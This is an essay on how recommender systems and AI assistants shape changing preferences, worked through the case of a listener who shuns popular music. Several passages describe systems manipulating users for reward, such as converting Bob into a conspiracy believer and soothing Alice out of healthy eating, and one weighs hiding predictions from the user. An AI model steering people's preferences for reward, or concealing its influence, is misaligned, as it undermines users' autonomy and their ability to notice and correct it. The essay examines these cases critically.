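| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that |
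| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if her tastes stay on their natural course | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Can still influence her, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every person she could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only doing nothing |

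The paper finds these weaknesses using small invented examples, so it doesn't show how often each standard would go wrong with real people. For our listener, the main options are to serve her latest taste, the rule behind it, the taste she would have had without the app, or the taste she endorses on reflection, or to leave the choice to her.

### The taste last observed

The simplest policy is to give her what her latest behaviour suggests she likes. The app can observe this, at least roughly, without claiming to know her better than she knows herself, and it can update its record as she changes. The policy also seems fair, because it follows the taste of the person who hears the music. For someone whose taste moves slowly, there seems to be no better policy.

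But our listener stops liking what the app supplies, so the app would put her off her favourites one by one, even though it described her tastes from the previous week accurately every time.

Over a longer period, this policy can also reward changing her, as in the earlier example of the narrow playlist. It can do so even if she strongly objects at first. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. The total is positive by the third, so a system that adds up his reactions as they happen will convert him.

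Judging everything by her original taste would remove that reward but could trap her. Suppose Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences, and he later loses interest by chance. A system that still uses the old preferences will try to convert him back. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

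Serving an old preference can even make a person miserable. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that judges by this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him.

### The rule behind the taste

A better description of our listener might explain why her favourites keep changing. Stuart Armstrong, in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, gives the example of wanting oranges only after a week of eating apples. Someone who wants apples today might wrongly expect to want them tomorrow. Armstrong therefore favours assessing preferences over time instead of at a single moment. A person might also have a meta-preference that covers the change, such as wanting to follow different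 tastes at different times.

Suppose our listener's enjoyment of a band follows an invented rule:

v = q − 4s − 3d

Here q is how much she would enjoy the band if she had found it herself and nobody she knew played it, s is the share of her acquaintances who play it, and d is 1 if the app supplied the band and 0 if she found it. For a band with q = 8 that a tenth of her acquaintances play, she gets 7.6 units of enjoyment if she found it and 4.6 if the app supplied it. Once half of them play it, those figures fall to 6 and 3.

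The rule stays the same in all four cases, as it does in the fashion models. A system that had learned the rule would predict that anything it supplied would start three points lower, so it might do better to leave a band where she was likely to come across it herself.

There may be a limit to how well an app can do this. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described "states that are essentially by-products", which people reach only while aiming at something else. Trying to be spontaneous, for example, gets in the way of spontaneity. The pleasure of discovering a band could be similar. An app can supply the band, but she hasn't really discovered it if the app arranged for her to find it.

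Elster's title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster also discussed the opposite case, in which people want things because they don't have them. While someone who likes little-known bands can be satisfied because there are plenty of them, someone who likes whatever is out of reach will lose interest in each thing she gets, however well the app predicts her taste. An app that learned this could hide a band for a month to make her want it more, and it would then be both following her rule and steering her.

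She may also dislike her own rule. In a 1971 paper (quoted in Pomona College teaching notes), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a first-order desire as a desire to do something. He thought humans were distinctive in also forming second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt (2005) later explained that people can notice what they feel and approve or disapprove of it. If our listener notices that she drops bands once her colleagues like them, she may think it petty. An app that applied her rule perfectly would then feed a habit she wants to lose.

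So the rule that best predicts her choices can differ from the rule she would like to live by. Her behaviour is good evidence of the predictive rule, but she may have to tell the app about her meta-preference. The framework in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* can't express that meta-preference directly, because doing so would require a reward function that scores the change from one reward function to another.

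### The taste she would have had without the app

If the worry is that the app has changed her, it could try to serve the taste she would have developed without it. The app can't alter that taste, so being judged by it creates no direct incentive to make her easier to please. An earlier simulation penalized preference shifts and used this taste as one of the baselines for measuring them.

But "without the app" could mean several things. She might have used a rival app, listened to the radio or relied on friends with large record collections. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right comparison depends on the setting. They suggest that for a teaching system, it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. A company could estimate the average taste of listeners it left alone, but it couldn't observe what this listener would have liked.

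The tastes she would have developed without the app may not be worth preserving, either. She might have become bored with music or heard only what her local café played. Kanwal and Tran point out that comparing against no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination. Even in easier cases, judging an app by the tastes people would have had without it gives it little credit for introducing them to something better.

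Suppose our listener would love a certain band if the app had never supplied it. The app works this out and puts the band on her playlist, but she dislikes it because the app chose it. The app has correctly identified what she would have liked in other circumstances, but supplying it doesn't recreate those circumstances.

The taste she would have had may therefore work better as a limit than as a target. Kanwal and Tran propose *bounded influence*, which restricts how far a system may move a person's preferences from a chosen baseline. Let Δ_t be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and without it. The system must satisfy

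Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t, and ΣΔ_t ≤ B

Here δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any time, and B is the budget for the sum of the gaps. Suppose that without the app she would have spent 60% of her listening time each month on little-known bands, but with it she spends 58%, 55%, 51% and then 46%. The gaps are 2, 5, 9 and 14 points. With a maximum gap of 10 and a budget of 25, the app stays within both limits for three months and breaks both in the fourth, when the total reaches 30.

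Such limits would have stopped the app from gradually wearing away her taste. But they would also count a welcome discovery against the app, and someone still has to decide how strict they should be. For a listener who wants her taste to change, tight limits would be another way of keeping it fixed.

### What she endorses on reflection

Our listener could instead look back over a year and judge whether she was glad of what the app did. This gives her the final say without requiring the app to preserve her old taste. The app could introduce her to music she had never considered, and she could disown an impulse that her clicks made look like a preference.

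Kanwal and Tran include *reflective endorsement* among their constraints on AI systems. It requires a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, measured by her preferences at the end of the period, to stay below a set level. But the system may have helped to produce those final preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her eventual satisfaction. It learns to soothe her worries about health because that satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely happy about it, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

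After a year of chart music, our listener might say that she is glad to have got over her snobbery. She may be right, but she would say the same if the app had worn her down, so we can't tell from her approval alone which happened. Nora Ammann, whom the paper cites on legitimate influence, looks at how a change of values came about, especially whether the person took an active part and could have stopped or redirected it. Few people would object if our listener decided to give the charts a fair hearing for a month and ended up loving them. She might come to love them just as much if the app replaced her playlist one song at a time while she was busy, but she would have played a much smaller part in the change.

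Most influence from recommenders falls between these cases. She can close the app, but she didn't choose how it changed her taste. Kanwal and Tran add a useful condition, *epistemic integrity*, which requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape their preferences. An app that labelled a band "undiscovered" when it had a million listeners would fail this condition, even if she enjoyed the band and was later grateful.

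ParetoUD is a more cautious policy. It allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it favors those that no alternative improves on. Suppose the app could turn our listener, who now searches for little-known bands, into a fan of the charts. She would approve of a playlist of hits after the change but object to it now, so the app couldn't offer it. A better search tool might be allowed, because she could use it with either taste and lose nothing.

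Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so a system following it would often do nothing. The paper concedes this and suggests that when nothing else passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems too strict for a music app, where one conceivable future self could rule out a playlist that every other self would enjoy.

Designers can't determine by mathematics alone which changes are acceptable. The paper points out that the influence in Bob's example could seem desirable if the same numbers described a different situation. Suppose he had disliked his first few gym visits and later loved going. Designers would still have to explain why that change was good for him and the other was not.

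### Leaving the choice to her

The app could avoid these judgments by giving our listener good ways to search and letting her decide. She could look through new releases, read about who played with whom, or hide bands with more than a thousand listeners. If she enjoys finding bands herself, this preserves that pleasure. It also suits a designer who isn't sure what the listener wants. Kanwal and Tran argue that when a system's estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain or unstable, it should favour keeping that person's options open over committing to its best guess.

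Leaving her to choose doesn't remove the app's influence, however. With millions of songs available, something has to appear at the top of the screen. An alphabetical list favours bands whose names begin with A, and a newest-first list favours the latest releases. But these orders don't depend on anything the app has learned about her, and she can easily understand them.

Many people would also find this policy a poor service. Someone who wants music while cooking may happily let the app choose, and making her search every evening would impose somebody else's idea of freedom on her. Even our listener sometimes wants the app to choose. The control she needs most may be over when it does, so she should be able to turn personal recommendations on as easily as off.

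### Where the regress stops

Suppose the app learns the listener's rule and starts leaving unknown bands where she is likely to come across them. She finds out and dislikes this as much as the playlist. The app can learn this and adjust again, but she can object to that adjustment too. One might conclude that no system could serve her.

Frankfurt's theory of desire faced a similar regress. If a second-order desire determines which first-order desire is truly a person's own, something must give the second-order desire its authority. A third-order desire would need its own source of authority, and so on. Frankfurt originally held that a person could end the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson called this arbitrary in 1975. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted the idea of decisive commitment was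 "terribly obscure".

Frankfurt's later view relied on satisfaction with the harmony of one's will as a whole. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, argues that an ambiguity in the original theory complicates Frankfurt's attempts to answer the regress. A preference-learning system also faces the problem of what produced the satisfaction. Our listener may have no wish to change anything because she likes how things are, or because, like the fox with the grapes, she has given up hoping for anything else.

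The app's problem differs from Frankfurt's because it depends partly on how strongly she reacts. Suppose an obvious playlist reduces her enjoyment by 3 units, learning about the hidden rule reduces it by another 1, and each further discovery reduces it by a third as much as the one before. Even if the discoveries never ended, she would lose only 4.5 units in total, all but about 0.17 of them from the first three. The app could stop adjusting after the third without doing her much harm. Experiments would be needed to find out whether anyone's reactions shrink this way, and hers may not.

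If they don't, she probably has a more general wish that the app not act on anything it learns about her. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested something close to this, a common and strong wish to follow one's own "illegible whims". No cleverer rule can satisfy such a wish, because using the rule would frustrate it. But the app can comply at every level by not using what it has learned.

If the app infers from her behaviour that she would rather be left alone, and therefore leaves her alone, it has again acted on a prediction about her. It can avoid this if she instructs it to leave her alone, or if it offers everyone the same section with no personal recommendations, because neither requires it to infer anything about her. She could still resent having her instruction followed, but then nothing the app did would suit her, and it would be odd to blame the app for that.

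### Whether the app could serve her in secret

If our listener dislikes knowing that the app has predicted her, the app could hide the prediction. It might place a band she would love in a list that looks the same for everyone. She finds the band, believes she came across it by chance, and enjoys both the music and the thrill of finding it. Nothing in her behaviour suggests that anything is wrong.

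Whether hiding the prediction serves her depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to avoid feeling predictable, secrecy works. In the model by Gorny and colleagues, people value the belief that they are free, so a forecast they never hear about doesn't make them worse off. But if she wanted the app not to predict her, a hidden prediction still goes against her wish, and hiding it keeps her from finding out.

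These wishes would look the same in the app's data. Both listeners would play the band and come back the next day, and neither would complain. An engineer who relied on that data would conclude that hidden prediction had solved the problem.

The company could ask for general permission without revealing each prediction. People give this kind of permission when they say they would like a surprise party but don't want to know the date. Our listener might agree to let the app occasionally plant a band for her to find. She would then have accepted the policy without being able to tell which finds the app had planned.

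Knowing the policy could spoil her real discoveries, though. Suppose she makes 80 real finds a year and the app plants another 20 that she can't tell apart from them. Finding a band herself is worth 3 extra units to her, and she discounts that value by the chance that the app planted the band. Each of the 100 finds then brings 2.4 extra units, for a total of 240, the same as her 80 real finds would bring at 3 units each without any planting. The planted bands may still be worth hearing, but they add nothing to her total pleasure in discovery. If the app kept the policy secret, the total would be 300, and the additional 60 would come entirely from her false belief.

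Secrecy has practical drawbacks too. When people can't see that a system is making predictions about them, they can't correct its mistakes or notice that it has begun to steer them. The app also can't hide a band's growing popularity from someone whose colleagues talk about music.

### Disclosure and the cost of control

Disclosure answers the objection to secrecy, but it can trigger the reaction that secrecy avoids. A company can reduce this conflict by telling every user plainly that it learns from their listening and what it does with the results, while keeping each person's profile on a page that she can open or ignore. Our listener could then check her profile when something seemed wrong, without seeing a description of herself every Monday.

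Controls let her act on what she learns, but they take effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead a user must look before it is worth training an app to recommend what she really wants. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Once one of those songs starts, she lets the music play. The app earns more when she listens longer, so it has an incentive to recommend the singer.

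The model divides such a user into a deliberate part, which decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive part, which determines how long she goes on. To change the recommendations, she has to refuse music that she would have partly enjoyed. If there are enough users like her, the app may adapt easily. Otherwise, she must look further ahead than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

recommendations, where r_b is the value to her of the music she really wants and r_a is the value of the tempting alternative. Suppose our listener gets 10 units from an obscure band and 8 from a famous one, but famous bands keep her listening twice as long. By refusing a famous band, she gives up 8 units now and gains 2 on each later recommendation. It takes four more recommendations to break even, so she must look more than five ahead, counting the one she refused. If the famous band were worth 9.5, she would have to look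 more than 20 ahead. A user who doesn't look that far ahead goes on accepting what the app offers, and Shirali describes her as aligned to the algorithm's objective.

A button for showing disinterest can make this easier. Suppose pressing it takes our listener 1 unit of effort. Listeners who prefer famous bands have no reason to press it, so the app can recognise her without her refusing the famous band completely. She can then play the famous band about half the time, which brings her 4 units on average, or 3 after subtracting the effort of pressing the button. Her sacrifice falls from 8 units to 5, and the required horizon falls from five recommendations to three and a half.

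These results come from game theory, and Shirali didn't test them on real users. The model assumes that users know how much they will enjoy each kind of music, and that the app accounts for their strategy. It also leaves out our listener's main complaint. The button helps the app identify what she likes, so it should bring her more suitable music, but it also makes the catering more precise. A button that stopped the app from using her history for the evening would be more useful to her.

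Many people won't use either button. In the MovieLens study described earlier, members ignored nearly 99% of prompts asking what they expected to like. A company therefore can't treat silence as consent to being predicted, and the app's default settings matter more than how many settings it offers.

### Declining to predict

An app could leave some things about our listener unpredicted even if it could predict them well. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Hildebrandt (2019) draws a related conclusion in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, that privacy should protect what nobody can compute about a person.

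Hildebrandt starts from the fact that computers work on data, and that something gets lost when a life is translated into data. The same life can also be translated in many ways. Our listener's history could describe a fan of guitar bands, someone who likes to hear things early, or someone who avoids her colleagues' music, and each description would lead an app to offer her something different.

People also form their sense of themselves partly by imagining how others see them and resisting that image. Hildebrandt draws on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the "I" from the "me". When I try to describe myself, I describe a "me" that others could also describe, but not the "I" doing the describing. Hildebrandt argues that people develop their agency by finding their way among many possible identities. Software that arranges their surroundings around a single computed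 identity leaves them less room to do so. On this view, the harm doesn't depend on whether the software's inference is correct. Even if an app correctly inferred that our listener was a fan of guitar bands, offering her only that music could make it harder for her to become a different kind of listener.

Even if the argument is right, an app could adopt one of the possible descriptions and predict her next song very well. The argument also applies to some extent to friends and families, who often have fixed ideas of what a person is like. But she can argue with her friends, and different friends have different ideas about her, while one app may choose most of the music she hears. So Hildebrandt gives a reason to limit how much of a listener's surroundings one prediction controls, which is weaker than a reason never to predict.

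Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic machine learning", in which the people a system will affect help design it and can challenge its choices. A music app could do this on a small scale by showing our listener several competing descriptions of her taste and letting her reject them all.

*The Right to Remain Incomputable* proposes an audit for the kind of harm that worries Hildebrandt. A system would fail if it could reliably steer people with small nudges and if long use reduced measures of their agency, such as how long they deliberate, compared with a chronological feed. The comparison is useful, but deliberation time is a doubtful measure of agency, since a listener may decide faster because she has stopped thinking or because she has learned what she likes.

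Declining to predict could mean keeping part of the app free of personal recommendations. Everyone would see the same new releases there, in an order that changed at random each day, and the app wouldn't record what anyone played. If it did, our listener's discoveries would end up in next month's playlist. She would have to sit through more bad music, though she might not mind. The listener who is cooking could stay with the recommendations.

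This combination would suit our listener better than any attempt to infer her taste perfectly. She could search without help when she wanted to discover something, and ask for recommendations when she was tired. It would protect her from announcement and catering whenever she chose. It would do much less about spread, because her settings control only her own app, and her colleagues may gladly let theirs recommend the bands she has just found.

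## When one person's taste depends on others not sharing it

If our listener's colleagues would enjoy the band she has just found, an app that recommends it to them serves them well but may spoil it for her. If the app keeps it from them for her sake, they miss music they would like. Some of these conflicts disappear when a recommender has enough music to offer, but others would remain even if it knew everyone's taste perfectly.

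### A game only one side can win

Suppose an office contains leaders and followers, and everyone in a group wears the same colour, either red or blue. Leaders are satisfied when they differ from the followers, and followers are satisfied when they match the leaders. If the leaders wear red and the followers wear blue, only the leaders are satisfied. If the followers then switch to red, only the followers are satisfied. The same holds with the colours swapped, so exactly one group is satisfied at any time. Even a recommender that could set everyone's colour would have to choose which group to satisfy.

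Cao, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions*, point out that one conformist facing one rebel is the game of matching pennies. Each player shows a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't.

The groups can take turns being satisfied, though, and a recommender can change how long each turn lasts. Suppose the leaders adopt a new style, the followers copy it 12 weeks later, and the leaders need another 4 weeks to move on. The leaders are satisfied for 12 weeks out of every 16. If a recommender shows followers what the leaders are wearing and the followers copy it after 2 weeks, the leaders are satisfied for only 2 weeks out of every 6.

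| Weeks to copy | Weeks to move on | Leaders satisfied | Followers satisfied | Changes of style per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 25% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 67% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 50% | 2.2 |

Faster copying gives each follower about 22 more satisfied weeks a year and each leader about 22 fewer. Total satisfaction can still rise because followers usually outnumber leaders. With 900 followers and 100 leaders, the average number of satisfied people rises from 300 to 633, which a company that measured average satisfaction would consider a success.

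That average leaves out the cost of changing. If every change means buying a £40 shirt, each person's yearly spending rises from £130 to about £347. A follower pays £10 for each extra satisfied week, which may be a fair price. A leader also pays the extra £217 but is satisfied less often. The shirt seller gains from both. Cao and colleagues note that people often throw away working items because they have gone out of fashion. Dropping a song costs a listener nothing, but a band whose fans leave after six weeks has little time to earn a living from them.

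The leaders may also speed up. In the table's third row, both groups react four times as fast as they did at first. Their satisfaction returns to its original level, but everyone now changes style 13 times a year.

### Followers who copy each other

The conflict is this complete only because the followers want to match the leaders in particular. If the followers instead want to wear what most people wear, everyone can be content. For example, 60 such conformists can all wear red while 40 rebels wear blue. Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026) prove in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* that the two-style game always has a stable arrangement when conformists outnumber rebels and everyone can see everyone else.

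Most people see only some other people's choices. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,681 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and counted a person as satisfied if at least half of her neighbours dressed as she would like. About 64% were satisfied when everyone chose at random. After dissatisfied people had repeatedly switched styles, the figure averaged 97% across many mixtures of conformists and rebels. It averaged 80% on networks closer to real friendships, where people had between 8 and 58 contacts. The more contacts people had, the fewer were satisfied. An app that shows users what millions of strangers are playing may therefore make it harder for them to be satisfied in this sense.

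Pei and colleagues also prove that in many large random networks, the chance that some arrangement suits everyone approaches zero as the network grows. This is compatible with the 97%, because a single badly matched pair is enough to rule out a stable arrangement. If a conformist and a rebel are each other's only contacts, the conformist will keep copying the rebel's style and the rebel will keep changing it, even if everyone else is content.

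### Being rare and ranking above others

Suppose each of 100 people wants a style that no more than four others wear. Twenty styles, each worn by five people, would satisfy them all. But if each wants to be one of the ten best-dressed people in the room, 90 will be disappointed, however many styles there are. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) quotes the economist Robert Frank's observation that the top places in a ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic."

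Our listener may love little-known bands because she wants rarity or because she wants rank. She could find out which by imagining that each of her colleagues had discovered a different obscure band. If that would please her or leave her indifferent, she wants rarity, and a recommender with a large catalogue can help. If it would bother her because she was no longer the one with interesting taste, she wants rank. Wanting to hear of a band before her colleagues do is also a wish for rank, since only one of them can be first.

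The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional goods* in 1976. Tyssedal interprets it as scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow, at least for some time and without a loss of quality. Hirsch thought such goods could lose their appeal in two ways. Some people enjoy a thing because it is scarce, so they enjoy it less when supply widens. Others enjoy it for what it is, but crowds get in the way, as when tourists flock to an "undiscovered" village. A listener who loved hearing a band in a room for eighty people loses that experience when the band starts filling arenas, even if she never cared who else liked it.

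Competition for positional goods can leave everyone worse off. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrates Hirsch's argument with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe to see over the crowd, and soon everyone else does too. Hirsch called the competition zero-sum, but Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly right, because the supply of some positional goods can grow a little. Wasted effort can also make the total negative.

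People care about rank more for some goods than for others. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most say they would choose four weeks of holiday when others get six over two weeks when others get one. Rank may likewise matter more for a playlist that colleagues can see than for music played through headphones.

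Frank also argues that local rank matters most, so a recommender can help a little. Splitting 100 people into groups of ten creates ten top places instead of one. An app that supports many small music scenes therefore lets more people be the expert in their own scene, although most members still won't be.

### Whether a wish that others go without should count

If our listener would rather her colleagues didn't hear the band, a system that adds up everyone's preferences must either count that preference or leave it out. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of utilitarianism based on preferences, excluded those that came from envy, malice, resentment or sadism. In his view, utilitarians give weight to other people's wishes out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige anyone to help her harm someone else out of spite.

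The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason based on equality. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will have herself, from external preferences, about what others will have. Suppose a colleague, Tom, would like the band. If the app counts our listener's wish that he not hear it, his chance of hearing it depends partly on what she thinks of him. She also gets a say over his music as well as her own, while Tom, who only wants to listen, gets a say over just his own.

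Neither argument clearly covers a listener who wishes Tom well but enjoys the band less once he plays it. The economist Ng, discussing Harsanyi, argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others' welfare, kind or malicious, where it makes someone's preferences diverge from her own welfare. On that view, a real drop in the listener's enjoyment would presumably still count. Dworkin might ask what caused the drop. He warned that personal preferences can depend on external ones, as when a white student prefers white classmates because of prejudice. If the band sounds worse to the listener because she looks down on Tom, counting her loss would give weight to her contempt.

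Whether her loss should count often makes no difference to what the app should do. If ten colleagues would each gain 3 units of enjoyment from the band and she would lose 4, the app should recommend it even if it counts her loss in full. If twenty fans would each lose 4, their total loss of 80 outweighs the colleagues' gain of 30, and the decision depends on whether the fans' loss counts. But the app may have a similar band that each colleague would enjoy by 2.8 units. Recommending that one instead reduces the colleagues' total gain by only 2 units, so giving even a small weight to the fans' loss would justify the switch.

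Some people lose out from others' purchases without wishing anyone ill. Frank (2008), *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of a job interview, where candidates in expensive suits make everyone else's suit look worse. Someone who buys a better suit in response may simply need the job. John Stuart Mill's test for limiting people's freedom is whether their actions harm others. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that many positional effects meet this test because they impose real economic costs as well as bad feelings. Losing a job is a much stronger case of such harm than having a song spoiled.

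People can also want to be distinctive to express who they are. Berger and Heath's students, for example, didn't want others to mistake them for members of another group. Someone can feel this way without wanting that group to go without anything.

People who avoid popular things can also be useful to everyone else, because they try unknown bands. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a rating site where most users chose highly rated items to review and some contrarians chose low-rated ones. One dishonest reviewer distorted the ratings, especially when there were few honest reviews. Raising the share of contrarians from zero to 10% prevented more damage than any further increase did. But the contrarians were better at stopping bad items from rising than at raising good ones back up after they had fallen.

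The simulation gives a reason to value a minority who look elsewhere, but its contrarians avoided high ratings, whereas our listener avoids large audiences. It also gives no reason to keep her discoveries secret, because other people benefit from her search only if they eventually hear what she found.

### What recommenders do to variety

A recommender can make one person's listening more varied without making anybody's taste rarer. Suppose 100 people each divide their time equally among the same 20 bands. Everyone's listening is varied, but they all share the same taste. If each person instead plays just one band, and each band has five listeners, their tastes are rarer but their listening isn't varied. Each band gets the same total playing time in both cases, so a company that looked only at those totals couldn't tell the cases apart.

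*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examined both individual and collective variety. They used records from Amazon and the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of shopping and listening with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets equal use and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it.

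At the end of the simulation, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had more varied listening. But individual variety fell over time at every level of reliance, including zero, so the recommenders can't be the whole cause. The simulated users drew 40% of the options they considered on their own from things they had already chosen, which probably contributed.

Collective results depended on the market and the software. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient from 0.71, when nobody followed its suggestions, to 0.95, when everyone always did. Changes on Last.fm were mild, and the most popular music gained plays mainly because existing listeners repeated it, while attracting almost no new ones. ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends things similar to what a person has already chosen, increased collective variety the most by bringing new listeners to obscure artists.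 That is good for those artists and for most listeners, but the same spread puts our listener off.

A company can also set a minimum level of variety for each person. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) proves that a recommender can do this while learning how someone's preferences change with what she has consumed. The proof assumes that she always has some chance of choosing any item on offer, and that the recommender can learn her whole pattern of preferences from a small range of situations. Such a minimum could keep her choices from narrowing, but it wouldn't stop the app from giving her colleagues the same varied list.

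AI assistants may affect whole groups in a similar way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, model people whose circumstances keep changing while their assistants pull them towards a record of their past values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, a person's values end up behind them by

(α + λ)v / (λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person learns from her surroundings. With the study's standard values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be if the assistant had no pull. Updating four times as fast would reduce the lag to 25v, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make values swing back and forth.

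Strong social influence can also erase differences between groups in the model. If one group's circumstances favour a value of +1 and another's favour −1, enough pull from neighbours brings both close to 0, which suits neither. But everyone in the model moves towards their neighbours, so it leaves out people who want to differ. Fashion also has no outside target like the groups' circumstances, because the best style for a leader depends on what the followers wear. Still, an assistant that kept offering leaders last month's style would hurt them. If leaders took 8 weeks to move on instead of 4, and followers still copied them after 12 weeks, leaders would be satisfied 60% of the time instead of 75%.

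### Slowing or limiting spread

A company could undo the effect of faster copying by waiting before it recommended the leaders' styles to followers. Lengthening the copying time from 2 weeks back to 12 would return leaders to being satisfied 75% of the time and followers 25%. In the office of 900 followers and 100 leaders, the average number of satisfied people would fall from 633 to 300, so only lower costs or fairness to the minority could justify the delay. Slowing both groups works better. If followers take 12 weeks to copy and leaders, without an app promoting new styles to them, take 12 weeks to move on, each group is satisfied half the time and people change style only about twice a year.

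With music, delay also hurts the bands, most of which want more listeners. A rule that kept a band obscure for our listener's sake could cost its members their income, and they have a stronger claim than she does. This is a strong objection to any limit that stops people from finding a band, but a weaker one to an app that just doesn't promote the band to everyone at once.

Recommending each item to only a small audience is more promising because the system can offer other people something else. Suppose an app recommends 30 bands a month to each of a million listeners and recommends no band to more than 1,000 of them. It needs at least 30,000 bands, which a large catalogue has, but the limit will give some listeners worse matches.

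A limit of 1,000 might not help our listener. Recommenders give similar music to people with similar habits, so her whole office could be among the 1,000. To prevent that, the app would need to know who her colleagues are, and she may reasonably think a rare band isn't worth that loss of privacy. Tastes may also keep shifting when people compare themselves only with a small circle. *Hipsters and the Cool* (2019), a game-theoretic study of fads, finds that behaviour that would settle down in a well-mixed crowd typically keeps changing when people respond only to those near them in a social network.

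Fans sometimes have their own reasons to limit how widely an item spreads. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who jointly boost niche items so that a recommender learns about a minority taste. In the model, this works only if they boost an item enough for the system to detect it, but not so much that the system starts recommending the item to the majority.

A milder measure is to hide play counts for a while. Fujisaki and Yang suggest delaying signs of popularity until an item has enough honest reviews, to make manipulation harder. The delay would also slow people who copy whatever is popular, without withholding any music from them. Our listener would also see fewer reminders of how many people share her taste, although her colleagues could still tell her.

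The app could also offer a common set of hits to listeners who like to share songs with their friends, and spread little-known bands thinly among those who would rather not. This draws on a result by Pei and colleagues that a stable arrangement always exists when no conformist is in contact with a rebel. But in a real office conformists and rebels sit next to each other, and a colleague who wants our listener's bands because they are hers won't be content with the hits. The app could protect her discoveries from him only by disappointing him.
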